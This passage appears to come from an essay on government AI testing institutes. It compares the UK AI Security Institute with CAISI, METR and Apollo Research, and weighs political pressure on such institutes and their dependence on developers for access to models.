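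Governments can also build and run tests themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, compared with 21 to 50 staff at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far less money. These figures date from January 2026.

The UK institute has released Inspect, free software for running tests, and worked with Gray Swan on AgentHarm, the benchmark of harmful agent tasks. It publishes only part of its methods and findings, but more than other government testers do. CAISI belongs to NIST, the agency that runs the face-recognition tests. In 2025, CAISI compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American models and found that DeepSeek's lagged behind.

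Esposito and Zhang want governments to fund public testing institutes because these don't need to sell anything to developers and their tests can serve everyone. One objection is that politicians control the institutes' budgets and priorities. A 2023 US executive order provided for safety evaluations, and a later administration revoked it. In December 2025, the international network of AI safety institutes changed its name and dropped the word "safety". Neither event shows that a government altered a test result. But if a government wants its own companies to win, its testing agency may find it easier to publish poor results for a foreign model than for a domestic one.

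Fees set in law could partly protect a public institute's budget, though lawmakers can change the law. Political pressure could also affect the body that licenses testers. Kalkar and colleagues write that this body need not be part of the government, and that it may be wise to shield it from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps.

The other objection is that public institutes need the developers' cooperation. CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without permission because anyone can download them, but a government institute without legal powers has to negotiate for access to closed or unreleased models, much as METR does. OpenAI and Anthropic have continuing arrangements with government institutes, while *Frontier AI Auditing* describes cooperation from Meta, Mistral and xAI as more variable. Public funding alone doesn't remove this dependence on developers. The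 US drug regulator gets the evidence it asks for because a company cannot sell a new drug without its approval, and no AI institute in the US or UK has that power over a model.
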